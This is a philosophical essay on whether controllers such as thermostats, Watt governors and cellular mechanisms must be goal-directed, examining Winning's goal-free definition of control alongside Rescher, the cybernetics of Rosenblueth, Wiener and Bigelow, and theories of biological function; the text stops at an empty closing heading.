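# Whether a Controller Must Be Goal-Directed, in the Weak or the Strong Sense

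## What a controller does, and why it seems to need a goal

A controller is a system that takes in signals and puts out settings that change something else. The usual example is a household thermostat. Engineers build controllers into aircraft, chemical plants and robots, and biologists use the same word for parts of the nervous system and for processes inside single cells, which nobody supposes have plans or wishes. Yet definitions of control often mention what someone desires, and people who work with control loops readily speak of a loop's goal. Philosophers have therefore asked whether a system must aim at something to be a controller, or whether only some controllers do.

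Winning's doctoral dissertation in philosophy and cognitive science, *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (2019), defines control without goals and then distinguishes two grades of goal-directedness, weak and strong. A later paper by Winning, *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, shows why the definition matters. Many philosophers of biology hold that a mechanistic explanation of a cell should mention only its parts, what they do and how they fit together. If "control" means the pursuit of a goal, a biologist who writes that one protein controls another has included a purpose in the explanation. The paper asks whether such an explanation can still count as mechanistic.

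### The parts of a control system

Suppose a house has a gas furnace and an electronic thermostat that someone has set to 20 °C. The thermostat controls one aspect of the furnace, whether it is on or off. Engineers call this aspect the control parameter. Control is always limited to some aspects of the thing controlled. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whose 1969 article on control Winning discusses at length, remarked that even a driver in full control of a car cannot make it go sideways.

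A thermostat uses a thermometer as its sensor. Its input is the thermometer's reading, and its output is the setting it gives the furnace. The input-output mapping determines which output goes with which input. A very simple mapping would set the furnace to "on" if the reading is at least half a degree below 20, and to "off" otherwise.

The 20 °C is the set-point, $r$, and the thermostat's reading is $T$. The thermostat calculates the error, $e = r - T$, and switches the furnace on or off depending on the size of the error. At 18 °C the error is 2, so the furnace runs. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and at a little over 19.5 °C the furnace stops. The room then cools until the error is large enough to start the furnace again. This is feedback because the furnace's output affects the thermostat's later readings, and it is negative feedback because the response counteracts the departure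 from the set-point. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that the furnace ran only when the room was warm, the feedback would be positive. A warm room would get hotter and a cold one would keep getting colder.

The control parameter is different from the variable that the sensor measures, though the two are easily confused. A thermostat switches the furnace on and off, but the room's temperature responds as intended only if the furnace works and the windows are closed.

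Real thermostats are usually a little more complicated, since a furnace that starts and stops at a single threshold will switch far too often. One remedy is to start it at 19.5 °C, stop it at 20.5 °C, and in between leave it as it was. The output then depends on a remembered value as well as on the reading. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, has a general notation for this. Robots often have controllers stacked in layers, and each layer computes its command to the layer below with a function

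$$\text{command}: S \times P_l \times C_h \to C_l$$

where $S$ is what the layer remembers, $P_l$ is what it receives from the layer below, $C_h$ is the command from the layer above and $C_l$ is the command that it sends down. In the house, $S$ is the furnace's last setting, $P_l$ is the thermometer reading, $C_h$ is the 20 °C that the householder has dialled in, and $C_l$ is "on" or "off". The set-point is one argument of the function among others.

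Control does not need feedback. A heating system could have its sensor on the outside wall of the house and a mapping that runs the furnace whenever the outdoor air is below 10 °C. The furnace has almost no effect on the outdoor air, so the output does not feed back into the input. Engineers call this open-loop control. The system has a sensor, a mapping and an output, but it has no set-point for the room and computes no error, so it may overheat the house on a cold, sunny day. Winning gives a simpler example, a light switch. Its position determines whether the lamp is on, and nothing in the switch responds to the lamp.

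So an argument that runs from set-points to goals will cover only some of the systems that engineers call control systems. (The thermostat here is electronic for a reason: Winning denies that an analog thermostat with no categories of its own is a controller, and calls it a regulator.)

### Where the goals come in

Winning quotes an engineering definition from Michael Khoo's textbook on physiological control, which describes a control system as a set of linked parts that can produce a "desired response" despite outside disturbances. Rescher defined positive control as the power to assure a desired result, and negative control as the power to prevent an undesired one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and required the controller itself to have desires, or something like them, about the states of something else.

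Winning offers a partly psychological explanation for why desire turns up in all three. People mostly notice control where it could serve somebody's purposes, so when they define the word, they think of cases in which somebody wants the result. Donald MacKay, a theorist of information and control, had already built a similar idea into the word's meaning. He held that to say A controls B is, at bottom, to say that if we could control A, then we could control B. This would explain why desire seems to be part of the concept, but it wouldn't show whether it actually is.

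The set-point also makes the thermostat seem to need a goal, because it looks like something the thermostat is after. The textbook's delivery robot gives the same impression more vividly. Its top layer sends a "target position" to the middle layer, which steers left if a whisker sensor touches an obstacle and otherwise heads for the target. An observer would say the robot was trying to get somewhere. But Winning points out that a researcher may call a set-point the goal of a feedback system and still explain the system's movement towards it as a plain causal disposition, like a spring's return to its resting length. On that explanation, the temperature moves towards 20 °C because of how the device is put together, and the fact that the temperature *ought* to be 20 °C plays no part in it.

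### The cybernetic account of purpose

The most influential attempt to tie purpose to feedback came out of the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aeroplane would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as produced by systems that reduce the gap between a present state and some other state.

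Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour using only an object's inputs and outputs. They first separate active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone. They call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully but a clock does not, because the clock's hands move in an orderly way but towards no particular final condition.

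They single out purposeful behaviour that is guided by feedback, in which the margin of error between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next. They call this behaviour teleological (the traditional word for what happens for the sake of an end) and treat "teleological" and "controlled by negative feedback" as synonyms.

Rosenblueth and colleagues kept a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, so the common summary of the paper, that it identifies purpose with negative feedback, is only nearly right. One example is a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast for any signal from the fly to correct it once it has begun. But they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require" negative feedback, because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. One can reconcile the two remarks for the frog, which sees the fly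 before it strikes. It is harder to reconcile them for another of their examples, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light.

By the 1943 account's criterion, the indoor thermostat is a teleological system because the error governs the furnace, but the version with the outdoor sensor is not. Even if fully accepted, the account therefore implies at most that feedback controllers have a purpose, not that every controller does.

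Richard Taylor attacked the paper early on, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply that he seemed to object to nearly everything in the paper, and they gave as examples their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition.

Both of those phrases cause trouble when the goal is missing, a case that became a standard objection. A prospector can dig for gold in a hill that has none. The digging is purposeful, but there is no gold for the prospector to reach a correlation with or to send back signals. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, takes up Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If we drop the requirement that the goal be reached, the crouching fits the hypothesis that the cat is after a bird just as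 well as the hypothesis that it is after a mouse. The natural reply is that the cat would have gone for a mouse if one had come out. Tugby argues that the obvious definitions based on this reply either admit counterexamples or are uninformative.

Rosenblueth and colleagues described a different kind of failure. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, correct too hard, overshoot further the other way, and swing more and more widely until it misses altogether. They compared this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum whose hand swings more and more wildly as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. In both cases the target is present, whereas the cat has no mouse to catch.

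A torpedo in an empty sea is in the cat's position, with no ship to steer by. A thermostat avoids this problem because it stores its temperature setting as a number. If the gas runs out in January, the device will go on using signals from the cold room to compute an error relative to 20 °C, although no room at 20 °C exists or will exist before spring. Someone who wants to say that the thermostat has a goal would therefore do best to locate the goal inside the device rather than out in the world. That answers the objection in this case, but they must then explain why a stored number should count as a goal when it could just as well be one more cause of the furnace's switching on.

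The objection is a serious problem for the idea that being directed at something *consists in* being guided by signals from it. It does not affect the weaker idea that any system that corrects itself by negative feedback is directed at something.

### Whose goal?

When someone says that a heating system has the goal of keeping a room at 20 °C, they may mean that the people who made or installed it had that goal, that it is convenient to describe the system that way, or that the system itself has the goal. One of these can be true without the others.

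Designers nearly always have goals, but that does not make their machines goal-directed. The engineer who designed the thermostat wanted warm rooms, and she would still have wanted them if the electrician had wired it backwards and the room had overheated. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that somebody designs a clock with a purpose, and somebody may use a gun for one, but neither is thereby purposeful in its own performance. A roulette wheel, they added, is designed for purposelessness. Tugby uses the name "system-property theory" for the family of accounts that descends from their 1943 paper. On that theory, a system that came together by accident could still be goal-directed, and a weapon's organisation could direct it at victims its designer never meant to harm. There is also a methodological reason to leave designers out, since explaining a machine's goal by its maker's intention explains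 one purpose by another.

Khoo's "desired response" and Rescher's "desired result" don't specify whose desire is meant. It is most likely the engineer's or the user's. Only Dennett requires the controller itself to have anything like a desire.

Attributing a goal to a controller can also help an observer predict what it will do. A householder who says that the thermostat is "trying to get to 20" can predict the furnace fairly well without looking inside the thermostat, though not when the sensor is outdoors on that sunny day. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes biologists who explain why female rats kill malformed offspring by saying that the rats don't want to waste resources on them. Okasha asks whether such statements report objective facts, reflect a human habit of seeing purposes everywhere, or are a useful way of thinking that need not be literally true. If the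 last is correct, the usefulness of "trying to get to 20" is little evidence that the thermostat has a goal.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, finds it implausible that whether a system has a goal depends on somebody taking the right sort of interest in it, rather than on facts about the system. If it did, goal-directed systems could not exist without human beings, and forms of life that nobody ever discovered would have no goals. Interest also doesn't seem to be enough to give a system a goal. A nudged marble will roll back to the bottom of its bowl, and a person may care a great deal whether it does, without the marble and the bowl being directed at anything.

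Theories of what makes a system itself goal-directed disagree about thermostats. Okasha sets out three that the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished. The intentional view models all goal-directedness on an agent that mentally represents what it wants, which a thermostat does not do. On the program view, held by the biologist Ernst Mayr, a goal-directed process depends on an evolved program that encodes its end. Mayr thought that negative feedback made such processes more precise but was not their essence. Nagel preferred the system-property view, on which a system is goal-directed if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points and compensate for disturbances along the way. A thermostat does this when it runs the furnace longer after someone has opened a window. (Nagel added a further condition to exclude cases like the marble.) In *Teleology*, Tugby says that the thermostats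 in his home are "arguably" goal-directed systems, a fair hedge because the answer depends on which theory one accepts.

The question is whether a controller must itself be goal-directed, and in Winning's terms it has two parts: is weak goal-directedness necessary for being a controller, and is strong goal-directedness necessary? "Necessary" means that nothing could be a controller without it, so showing that many controllers, or all the interesting ones, are goal-directed doesn't answer either part. A single controller that lacked one kind would show that kind to be unnecessary, provided that nobody had tailored the definition of a controller to include that example.

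## A definition of control that does not mention goals

Winning defines control mostly by revising Rescher's 1969 article. Winning keeps Rescher's idea that a controller can assure or prevent a result, but drops the word "desired".

### Control and influence

Rescher pictures a reservoir that empties through a single pipe with two shut-off valves, one after the other. A different person works each valve, and water flows only while both are open. Either person can stop the flow alone, so each has full negative control over it. Neither can make the water flow alone, because the other may have closed theirs. In Rescher's terms, each has partial positive control over the flow, and jointly they have full positive control. If each valve instead sat on its own pipe out of the reservoir, either person could ensure an outflow alone, but it would take both to prevent one.

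How much control someone has depends partly on the mechanism connecting them to what they control. Winning distinguishes this degree of control from how effectively they exercise it. Someone who drives to a pub, drinks too much and drives home has the same degree of control over the car in both directions, since the steering still works and nobody else has a hand on the wheel. But the control is less effective on the way home, because the driver notices fewer fine differences and corrects more slowly.

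Partial control is still control, and Rescher contrasts both full and partial control with influence, the capacity to make an outcome more or less likely. Taking vitamin pills may lower someone's chance of catching a cold, but it doesn't give them even partial control over their colds. Similarly, a crooked casino controls the outcome of a roulette spin if it can choose the number at which the wheel stops, but influences the outcome if it can only shift the odds.

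### Taking the desire out

The word "desired" adds very little to the pipe example. A's ability to stop the water doesn't depend on whether A wants a dry field, wants a wet one or has no opinion. But Winning notices that a reader could also take Rescher's other words, such as "assure" and "decisively", to imply a person with an interest in the outcome. Someone who needs an outcome will want more than slightly improved odds, so perhaps influence becomes control when it is strong enough for that person to rely on. On this reading, control requires somebody, actual or potential, who cares about the result.

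That would be tolerable for furnaces and cars. It fits badly with the way biologists apply the word to nerve circuits and single molecules.

Winning therefore explains the difference between control and influence without mentioning anyone's confidence. Assuring one outcome means ruling out its alternatives. Under one condition, the controller sets the control parameter to one value and no other, and under a different condition, it sets the parameter to a different value. Winning calls this selection. The pattern would exist even without an observer to rely on it.

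One of Rescher's examples is hard to treat this way. The navigator of a wartime aircraft is the only survivor of its crew and is frantically trying the controls to learn what they do. Rescher says that the navigator "is in control of" the aircraft, because it responds to his settings, but doesn't yet "have control over" it, because he can't match the settings to his purposes. Only the first kind of control can be defined without mentioning desire. Winning uses the example to illustrate effectiveness, and so treats the navigator's purposes as relevant to how good his control is, but not to whether it exists. That is reasonable, but it means the definition captures only one of two things that people ordinarily mean by control.

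Rescher's line also becomes less sharp in the later paper, where Winning allows that a system with a fully specified mapping may give its outputs only with certain probabilities. A device that turns the furnace on in only nine out of ten cases of cold doesn't assure anything in Rescher's sense, but it still settles on one of two settings each time.

### What a controller must have

Selection requires alternatives, but MacKay pointed out that any actual switch is an array of molecules in the only state compatible with its past. Described as molecules, it has no other possible state at that moment. A two-way switch has two possible states only under a description that leaves out nearly all the molecular detail, and such descriptions usually come from people. If control existed only relative to an engineer's description, Winning's definition would still depend on the engineer, though no longer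 on the engineer's desires.

Winning's solution, in *Internal perspectivalism* (2020), is that some devices leave out detail by themselves. The idea comes from the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee and the philosopher Fred Dretske. An enzyme normally either binds a molecule or doesn't. The molecules it binds vary slightly in shape, but these variations make no qualitative difference to the reaction, so the enzyme in effect sorts molecules into two types. Pattee calls this a selective loss of detail. Winning says that a system that sorts in this way has a "perspective", meaning a fixed scheme of types and nothing mental. Two things belong to the same type for a system if the system responds to them in the same way.

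A controller needs a discrete set of outputs so that it has alternatives to select from, and it needs inputs as a basis for selecting. A tossed coin can land either way, but it doesn't select anything. A person can, however, use the result as an input to their own selection. Winning adds that an assured output must be predictable from some variable other than the output itself, and that this variable must also take discrete values.

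That last requirement adds less than it seems to. Suppose that $x$ is the physical quantity at the sensor, that $O$ is a finite set of outputs, and that a function $f$ fixes the output for every $x$. Then $f$ already divides the inputs into classes, one for each output $o$ that the device can give:

$$f^{-1}(o) = \{x : f(x) = o\}$$

A device that runs the furnace when the reading is below 19.5 °C, and only then, puts 12 °C and 17 °C in the same category. Winning describes a system with two stages, $f(x) = m(q(x))$, where $q$ sorts the readings into categories and $m$, the input-output mapping, assigns an output to each category. Detail is lost in $q$, which gives many different readings the same category.

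Winning calls any system of this kind an observer-worker system. It observes by sorting its inputs. "Worker" comes from thermodynamics, where work is an orderly transfer of energy, such as the push of a piston, and heat is disorderly motion. Physicists have no universal rule for how orderly a transfer must be to count as work. Boltzmann's formula $S = k \ln W$ measures disorder but doesn't supply a cut-off. ($S$ is the system's entropy, $k$ is a constant, and $W$ is the number of equally probable configurations open to the system.) One textbook puts the cut-off at macroscopic forces, which would exclude the work that single proteins do in a cell. Winning proposes that each observer-worker system sets its own cut-off. The patterns it can recognise or produce count as work, and the detail to which it is insensitive counts as incoherent motion.

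An observer-worker system is a controller only if its outputs all assign values to one control parameter. A digital volume knob meets this condition, since every level it sets is a value of the same parameter, volume. A factory robot that inspects other robots, sends the worn ones for repair, scraps the corroded ones and leaves the sound ones alone does not meet it. The robot has a fixed response to each kind of input, but repairing and scrapping are not values of a single parameter. Winning bases the condition on Rescher's remark that control is always over some aspect of a thing. Without a common parameter, the system would do various kinds of work on its surroundings without controlling any aspect of them.

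A critic could reply that the inspecting robot does set one parameter, the fate of the robot in front of it. Winning's partial answer, borrowed from the philosopher Rick Grush, is that a controller's outputs must fall in a natural order along a dimension, as volume levels do and fates don't. But any order satisfies this condition when there are only two outputs, as with a light switch, so it excludes very few two-valued devices.

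MacKay preferred to keep the word "control" for devices like valves and rudders, whose inputs determine the form of the output without supplying all its energy, rather than levers and springs, whose inputs supply all of it. Winning rejects this restriction in the dissertation, using the example of a bicycle gear shifter that clicks. Nothing happens until the rider's push passes a threshold, and then the push itself moves the chain to the next gear, so the shifter is a controller whose input supplies all the energy. But in the later paper, Winning adopts a version of MacKay's condition, under which a signal plays a control role only if it supplies a disproportionately small share of the energy or resources needed for its effect. The gear shifter would fail that test. The disagreement doesn't affect the question about goals, since neither position mentions them.

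A definition of control could also include a condition about a controller's normal behaviour. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd argues that an agent's control depends on how closely its behaviour matches an intention. Shepherd also requires the behaviour to come about through a causal pathway that is normally, in a statistical sense, responsible for the agent's successes. Winning objects that a newly built controller would then control nothing the first time it ran, because it would have no previous successes. This objection seems hasty, because Shepherd counts successes over a range of counterfactual circumstances, and a new machine can succeed in those. Winning also avoids the requirement for a separate reason, a general distrust of counterfactual accounts of norms, and ties the mapping to the physical pathways that a device actually contains.

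### A device with three input categories

Suppose a motorised flap ventilates an attic. A digital thermometer on the outside wall outputs the temperature in whole degrees, and a chip compares the reading with two stored thresholds and sets the flap accordingly.

| Outdoor reading | Input category | Setting of the flap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 °C or lower | cold | shut |
| 10 °C to 25 °C | mild | open |
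| 26 °C or higher | hot | shut |

The control parameter is the flap's position. Readings of 12 °C and 24 °C both count as mild, and the difference between them does not affect the flap. Cold and hot weather produce the same setting, so someone who watched only the flap could not tell whether the chip had three categories or two, "mild" and "not mild". They would have to look inside, where the chip registers which of three ranges the reading falls in. For Winning, the number of rows in the table is a fact about the device, and an observer can get it wrong.

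Changing the device shows what each condition contributes. If a random number generator replaced the thermometer, the flap would still open and shut, but nothing would select its position based on the weather. If a wax-filled piston pushed the flap a little wider with every fraction of a degree, neither the temperatures nor the flap positions would be divided into categories. If mild weather opened the flap and hot weather rang a bell, the device would still be an observer-worker system, but its outputs would no longer be settings of one parameter.

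### Thermostats, governors and the sun

The wax piston is what Winning calls a regulator. Winning's own example is an analog thermostat that works by simple negative feedback. If the thermostat has no categories of its own for temperatures and heater settings, nothing about it determines what temperature it represents. People can still use it to control a room's temperature, but Winning says the person who designed or installed it is then the controller.

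Many old thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it cools until it closes an electrical contact. The strip bends continuously, but the furnace is either on or off, and all temperatures below the threshold have the same effect on it. By the argument about $f^{-1}$, such a thermostat does sort temperatures, and it closely resembles the clicking gear shifter, which the dissertation counts as a controller. A clearer case of a regulator is the thermostat on a radiator, in which wax or liquid expands with warmth and gradually narrows a valve. So some versions of the engineer's standard example fail Winning's definition, but not all do, and being old-fashioned doesn't determine which ones fail.

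Winning discusses the Watt governor, which steadies the speed of a steam engine, in more detail. The engine turns a shaft with hinged arms, which swing higher as the shaft speeds up. A linkage from the arms then partly closes a valve, reducing the flow of steam. Every small change of speed slightly moves the arms and the valve, and no part of the governor stores a target speed to compare with the actual one. A technician may say that the governor is set for a certain speed, but Winning regards this as an idealisation that others could draw differently. Nothing in the governor marks the difference between running normally and correcting a disturbance. Winning makes the same complaint about simple negative feedback in general, because it is a matter of interpretation how far the variable must stray from the set-point before this counts as a malfunction.

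The sun is the extreme case. Its gravity keeps the planets in regular orbits, so if regular influence were enough for control, the sun would control the planets. Winning says that it only regulates them. The pull on a planet of mass $m$ at distance $r$ is $GMm/r^2$, where $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is a constant. Every difference in distance changes the pull, so the sun doesn't lump any distances together. Kapp drew a similar line in *Problems and Theories of Causation*, a paper read in 1951. The Greeks thought that the sea god Neptune controlled the tides, and Kapp says that when later thinkers put the moon in Neptune's place, they introduced the idea of causation without control. Kapp's example of a controller is a god, but a light switch would be enough for Winning. Calling the sun a regulator stretches the term, though, because Winning introduces regulators as devices that people can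 use as controllers or interpret as such, and nobody uses the sun to control the planets.

It is still odd to deny that Watt's governor is a controller. Winning replies that the terminology departs from ordinary usage on purpose, and that a regulator may be highly effective. This answers the complaint about words, but the account still has a strange consequence. Suppose an installer fits a digital thermostat in one room and a wax one in the next, and adjusts them so well that their temperature records look alike. Winning has to accept that the digital thermostat controls the heating in its room while the installer controls it in the other, because the account makes control depend on how a device is built and not on how well the room stays warm.

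Winning's conditions sort devices by whether they have categories, and devices that look goal-directed end up on both sides. The governor fails the conditions, though it continually corrects itself and people readily credit it with a goal. The light switch passes, but so does the digital thermostat, which has feedback and a stored set-point. The thermostat's result counts against the suspicion that Winning chose the conditions to get rid of awkward cases.

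### Continuous control

The demand for categories is harder to defend where control is continuous. An analog circuit can hold a motor at a steady speed by feeding back a continuously varying voltage, and engineers call that circuit a controller. Winning says such devices approximate what a controller in the strict sense would do. An engineer could equally say that a digital controller approximates an analog one, since engineers often design a digital controller by working out a continuous one first and then converting it.

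One of Winning's own examples is hard to reconcile with the dissertation's conditions. In the later paper, Winning imagines biologists identifying a group of proteins that adjusts a bacterium's sensitivity to changes in the concentration of a chemical. The sensitivity falls roughly in inverse proportion to the background concentration, a relationship known as Weber's law. Winning treats the adjustment as a control operation. But inverse proportion is a continuous relation, so under the dissertation's conditions the proteins would form a regulator unless they sorted concentrations into categories.

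The dissertation's discussion of the heart suggests a reply. Winning argues there that many small sorters can add up to a large one, and that the detail lost at the higher level is the sum of what each small sorter loses. A receptor molecule normally either binds a chemical or doesn't, so the smooth curve for the whole bacterium might be the sum of many yes-or-no responses. This reply could work for the bacterium, although Winning makes the argument about biological functions, not graded control. It would not work for Watt's governor, whose arms don't sort anything.

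Even digital devices are only approximately discrete, because the voltage in a chip passes through intermediate values whenever it switches. Winning's wording allows for this. Winning says that the binding of a molecule is "much more like a discrete process than a continuous one", and the dissertation calls the signal from a light switch "effectively" binary. But then somebody has to decide how close to discrete a process must be to count, which looks like the sort of interpretive decision that disqualified the governor.

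Winning has no reply to this, but a possible one comes from electronics. A digital circuit drives an intermediate voltage towards one of two stable levels, so a small disturbance at the input disappears before the signal reaches the output. In the governor, a small disturbance carries through to the valve. This difference is a matter of degree, but it is physical and doesn't depend on who is describing the device.

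### Control and proper function

Winning rejects biological function as an alternative to desire for defining control. On the functional account, control is whatever influence a part has when it is doing its job. This counts too much as control, because a healthy heart's job is to have a strong effect on the blood, yet pumping is not in itself control. It also leaves out some cases of control, since a switch that came together by accident could control a lamp without having any job to do.

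The second half of this argument depends on where functions come from. On one popular theory, the function of a trait is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. Winning objects with a story about mice whose hearing evolved to pick up the frequency band in which the local hawks are noisy. A mutation then makes some hawks nearly silent in that band, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. The mouse's hearing has malfunctioned if its function is to detect hawks, but not if its function is to detect noisy hawks. The history of selection fits both descriptions, so it doesn't determine which is correct.

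Winning looks instead for parts of an organism that monitor other parts. Some proteins in a cell detect misfolded proteins. When too many misfolded proteins build up, the detecting proteins can trigger the production of more molecules that help with folding, slow down protein synthesis or, in bad cases, cause the cell to destroy itself. Because these monitors respond to some conditions and not others, they determine what counts as malfunction in the parts they monitor.

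A controller does not need a monitor. The chip controls the attic flap even though no component checks whether the chip is working. On Winning's theory, the system therefore contains no standard by which the chip could malfunction, and a householder who complains that the chip is faulty is applying a standard from outside.

### A standard without a goal

Winning still calls control normative, but the norm is the input-output mapping itself. In the attic, "mild" is paired with "open", so Winning would say that an open flap is appropriate to mild weather from the chip's perspective. The definition of control is normative too. To control something is to influence the right aspects of it in the right ways at the right times, and either an outside observer's perspective or the system's own may determine what is right. A standard set by the system's own perspective covers very little, and doesn't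 imply that the attic ought to be dry or that anybody is better off with the flap open.

The model for this is the philosopher John Haugeland's account of norms among creatures that conform to one another's behaviour. Haugeland observed that norms have an if-then form, connecting kinds of circumstance with kinds of behaviour. Chess players who had never written down the rules would still have to pick out the same piece as the king whenever they moved it, protected it or castled. Haugeland also said that such norms need not benefit the individuals or the group. If that is right, a standard doesn't have to serve a goal, and Winning's position is at least coherent.

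But Haugeland's creatures also encourage conformity and discourage deviation, which he thought gave their norms force. Winning relies on the same idea in the theory of function, where the cell's monitors enforce the norms, and cites Stephen Turner's remark that norms "are identifiable only by observing what happens if they are breached". Nothing in the attic responds to a breach, and it is hard even to say what a breach would be. Suppose a fault makes the chip shut the flap in mild weather. Winning says that a light switch that stops working properly also stops grounding its standard, which only an outside observer can then go on applying. By the same reasoning, the table stops being the chip's standard as soon as the chip departs from it. The chip can never fall short of its own standard, so the standard looks a lot like a description of what the chip does.

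A possible reply, which Winning doesn't develop, is that the failure can lie outside the chip. If paint has stuck the flap to its frame, the chip still assigns "open" to a mild reading but the flap stays shut, so the mapping doesn't match the flap's actual position. The standard would then rule something out. By Rescher's test, however, the chip would also have lost control of the flap, because it could not assure the flap's position.

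The difficulty is serious for the claim that controllers are normative, but it barely affects the account of what controllers are. Winning later concedes that even if a regular input-output relation were enough for a norm, the norm would explain nothing in a mechanistic model. A reader who rejects the talk of standards can still use the same conditions to tell a controller from a regulator.

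## Why an input-output mapping need not aim at anything

In the dissertation, Winning says that a controller's input-output mapping need not involve goal-directedness in either the weak or the strong sense. Winning doesn't lay the reasoning out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. What makes a device a controller is that it maps input categories of its own to settings of a control parameter.
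2. Anyone can specify such a mapping completely by listing the setting that goes with each category.
3. The list need not mention any result that the settings should bring about.
4. So a device can be a controller without having a goal.

The opening premise is Winning's definition, so a reader who rejects the definition has no reason to accept the conclusion. The claims about the list are easy to check against the attic flap, because its whole mapping is a table of three rows. The table doesn't mention a dry attic, even though somebody presumably installed the flap to keep the attic dry.

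The conclusion doesn't yet follow, because a definition can leave out a feature that everything satisfying it must have. A geometer can define a triangle as a closed figure with three straight sides, without mentioning angles, yet every triangle has three angles. Similarly, the absence of goals from the list shows only that they are not part of what Winning means by "controller", not that a controller could exist without a goal. To show that, Winning needs an actual device that meets the definition and has no goal.

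A light switch is an input-output mapping that has no goal. Nothing in it represents a lit room, and if the bulb has blown, the switch doesn't find another way to light the room. Its user has a goal, but the switch itself has none under any of the three theories that Okasha took from Nagel. With this example added, the argument works for anyone who accepts the definition. The result is modest, because a light switch is a very simple controller, and devices with set-points seem much more goal-directed.

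### From a light switch to a ship's rudder

Winning treats the situation-action rule, which the computer scientist Gary Drescher distinguished from the situation-result rule, as the simplest kind of mapping. "If the switch is up, close the circuit" is a situation-action rule, while "If the switch is up, make the room light" is a situation-result rule because it names an end. A person told to make the room light would fetch a torch when the bulb blew, but the switch would still only close the circuit.

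Another name for a negative-feedback device is a homeostat. The digital house thermostat is one, and its rule is

$$f(T, r) = \begin{cases} \text{on} & \text{if } r - T \ge 0.5 \\ \text{off} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the reading and $r$ is the set-point. Here something that looks like an end does appear in the mapping. But suppose the householder leaves the dial at 20 °C for good. The manufacturer could then fit a cheaper chip that does no subtraction and simply runs the furnace at 19.5 °C or below. The two chips give the same output for every reading, yet only one of them contains the number 20. Someone who thinks that the stored number is the thermostat's goal has to say that the expensive chip has a goal and the cheap one doesn't. That is a possible view. On that view, however, the goal depends on how the chip works out its output, and not on which output goes with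 which input.

The mapping doesn't even determine whether the temperature will approach 20 °C. Suppose an electrician disconnects the chip from the furnace and connects it to an air conditioner. At 19 °C the chip now starts the air conditioner, so the feedback is positive, as it was in the thermostat wired backwards, yet the table of readings and settings hasn't changed. Winning says that the outputs of a feedback controller usually compensate for changes in the measured variable because the designer intended them to. Whether they do depends on the equipment the controller is connected to.

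More elaborate devices make one variable follow another. Winning calls this coordination, and defines it as control in which the inputs also fall in a natural order and the output changes steadily in one direction as the input rises. If the output rises with the input, then

$$x_1 < x_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1) \le f(x_2)$$

A digital volume knob is an example, since turning it further never makes the music quieter. A servomechanism combines coordination with feedback. Its set-point is not fixed, because another controller keeps adjusting it to match something else, such as the position of a joystick. Winning borrows an example from John Milsum, who wrote on biological control systems. A ship's power steering mostly holds a fixed set-point while the ship crosses an ocean, but in port it works as a servomechanism. If $w$ is the position of the wheel and $y$ is the measured angle of the rudder,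 the steering could work by the rules

$$r = g(w), \qquad u = f(r - y)$$

where $g$ turns wheel positions into set-points for the rudder and $u$ is the command to the steering motor. These two functions completely specify what the device does. The berth that the ship is heading for isn't in them, though the helmsman can see it from the bridge.

Even so, a servomechanism is a poor example of a controller without a goal. Winning explains weak goal-directedness in terms of arrangements in which one controller steers another, and a servomechanism is such an arrangement. It may therefore be weakly goal-directed even though its equations don't mention a goal. The light switch and the knob are safer examples.

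### Telling control from mere causation

In the later paper, Winning raises the worry that if control doesn't require a goal, it may seem to be nothing more than causation. Whatever a part of a cell does is a response to some condition, so a biologist could call the response a detection. Any effect of that response carries information about the condition, so it could count as a signal. Any further effect could then count as control, which would make every chain of causes a control pathway.

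Winning distinguishes control from other causation by two criteria, rather than by the more obvious one that control serves a purpose. The first is that the condition detected is systematically related to the effect on the controlled mechanism. The second is MacKay's energy condition, that the signal supplies little of the energy for its effect.

A comparison shows how much the energy condition contributes. Imagine an electric heater whose power is proportional to the error. (The dissertation would call this a regulator because it varies continuously, but it makes the mathematics easier.) If the room starts cold and loses no heat, its temperature obeys

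$$\frac{dT}{dt} = k(r - T), \qquad T(t) = r + (T_0 - r)e^{-kt}$$

where $T_0$ is the starting temperature and $k$ depends on the heater and the room. The error shrinks by the same proportion in every minute. A mug of hot coffee on the kitchen table follows the same equation, with $r$ now standing for the temperature of the kitchen. Nobody supposes that the coffee is trying to reach room temperature. The equation therefore supports Winning's claim that the movement towards a set-point can be a plain causal disposition.

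But it also makes the heater seem no more of a controller than the kitchen. MacKay's condition separates them. In the heater, a faint current from the sensor governs a supply of perhaps two kilowatts. In the mug, the heat flowing out is the entire effect, and no weak signal governs a larger flow. Winning gives no figure for how small the signal's share must be, so some cases will be doubtful. But the doubt is about energy, which an engineer could measure without asking what anything is for.

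According to Winning, a mechanistic description of a control pathway must also leave out words such as "appropriate", "too many" and "enough". Biologists can still use these words in conversation. When they ask what generates the signal that a cell *should* divide, they may want only the chemistry of how the cell releases a certain molecule.

### Closed-ended and open-ended control

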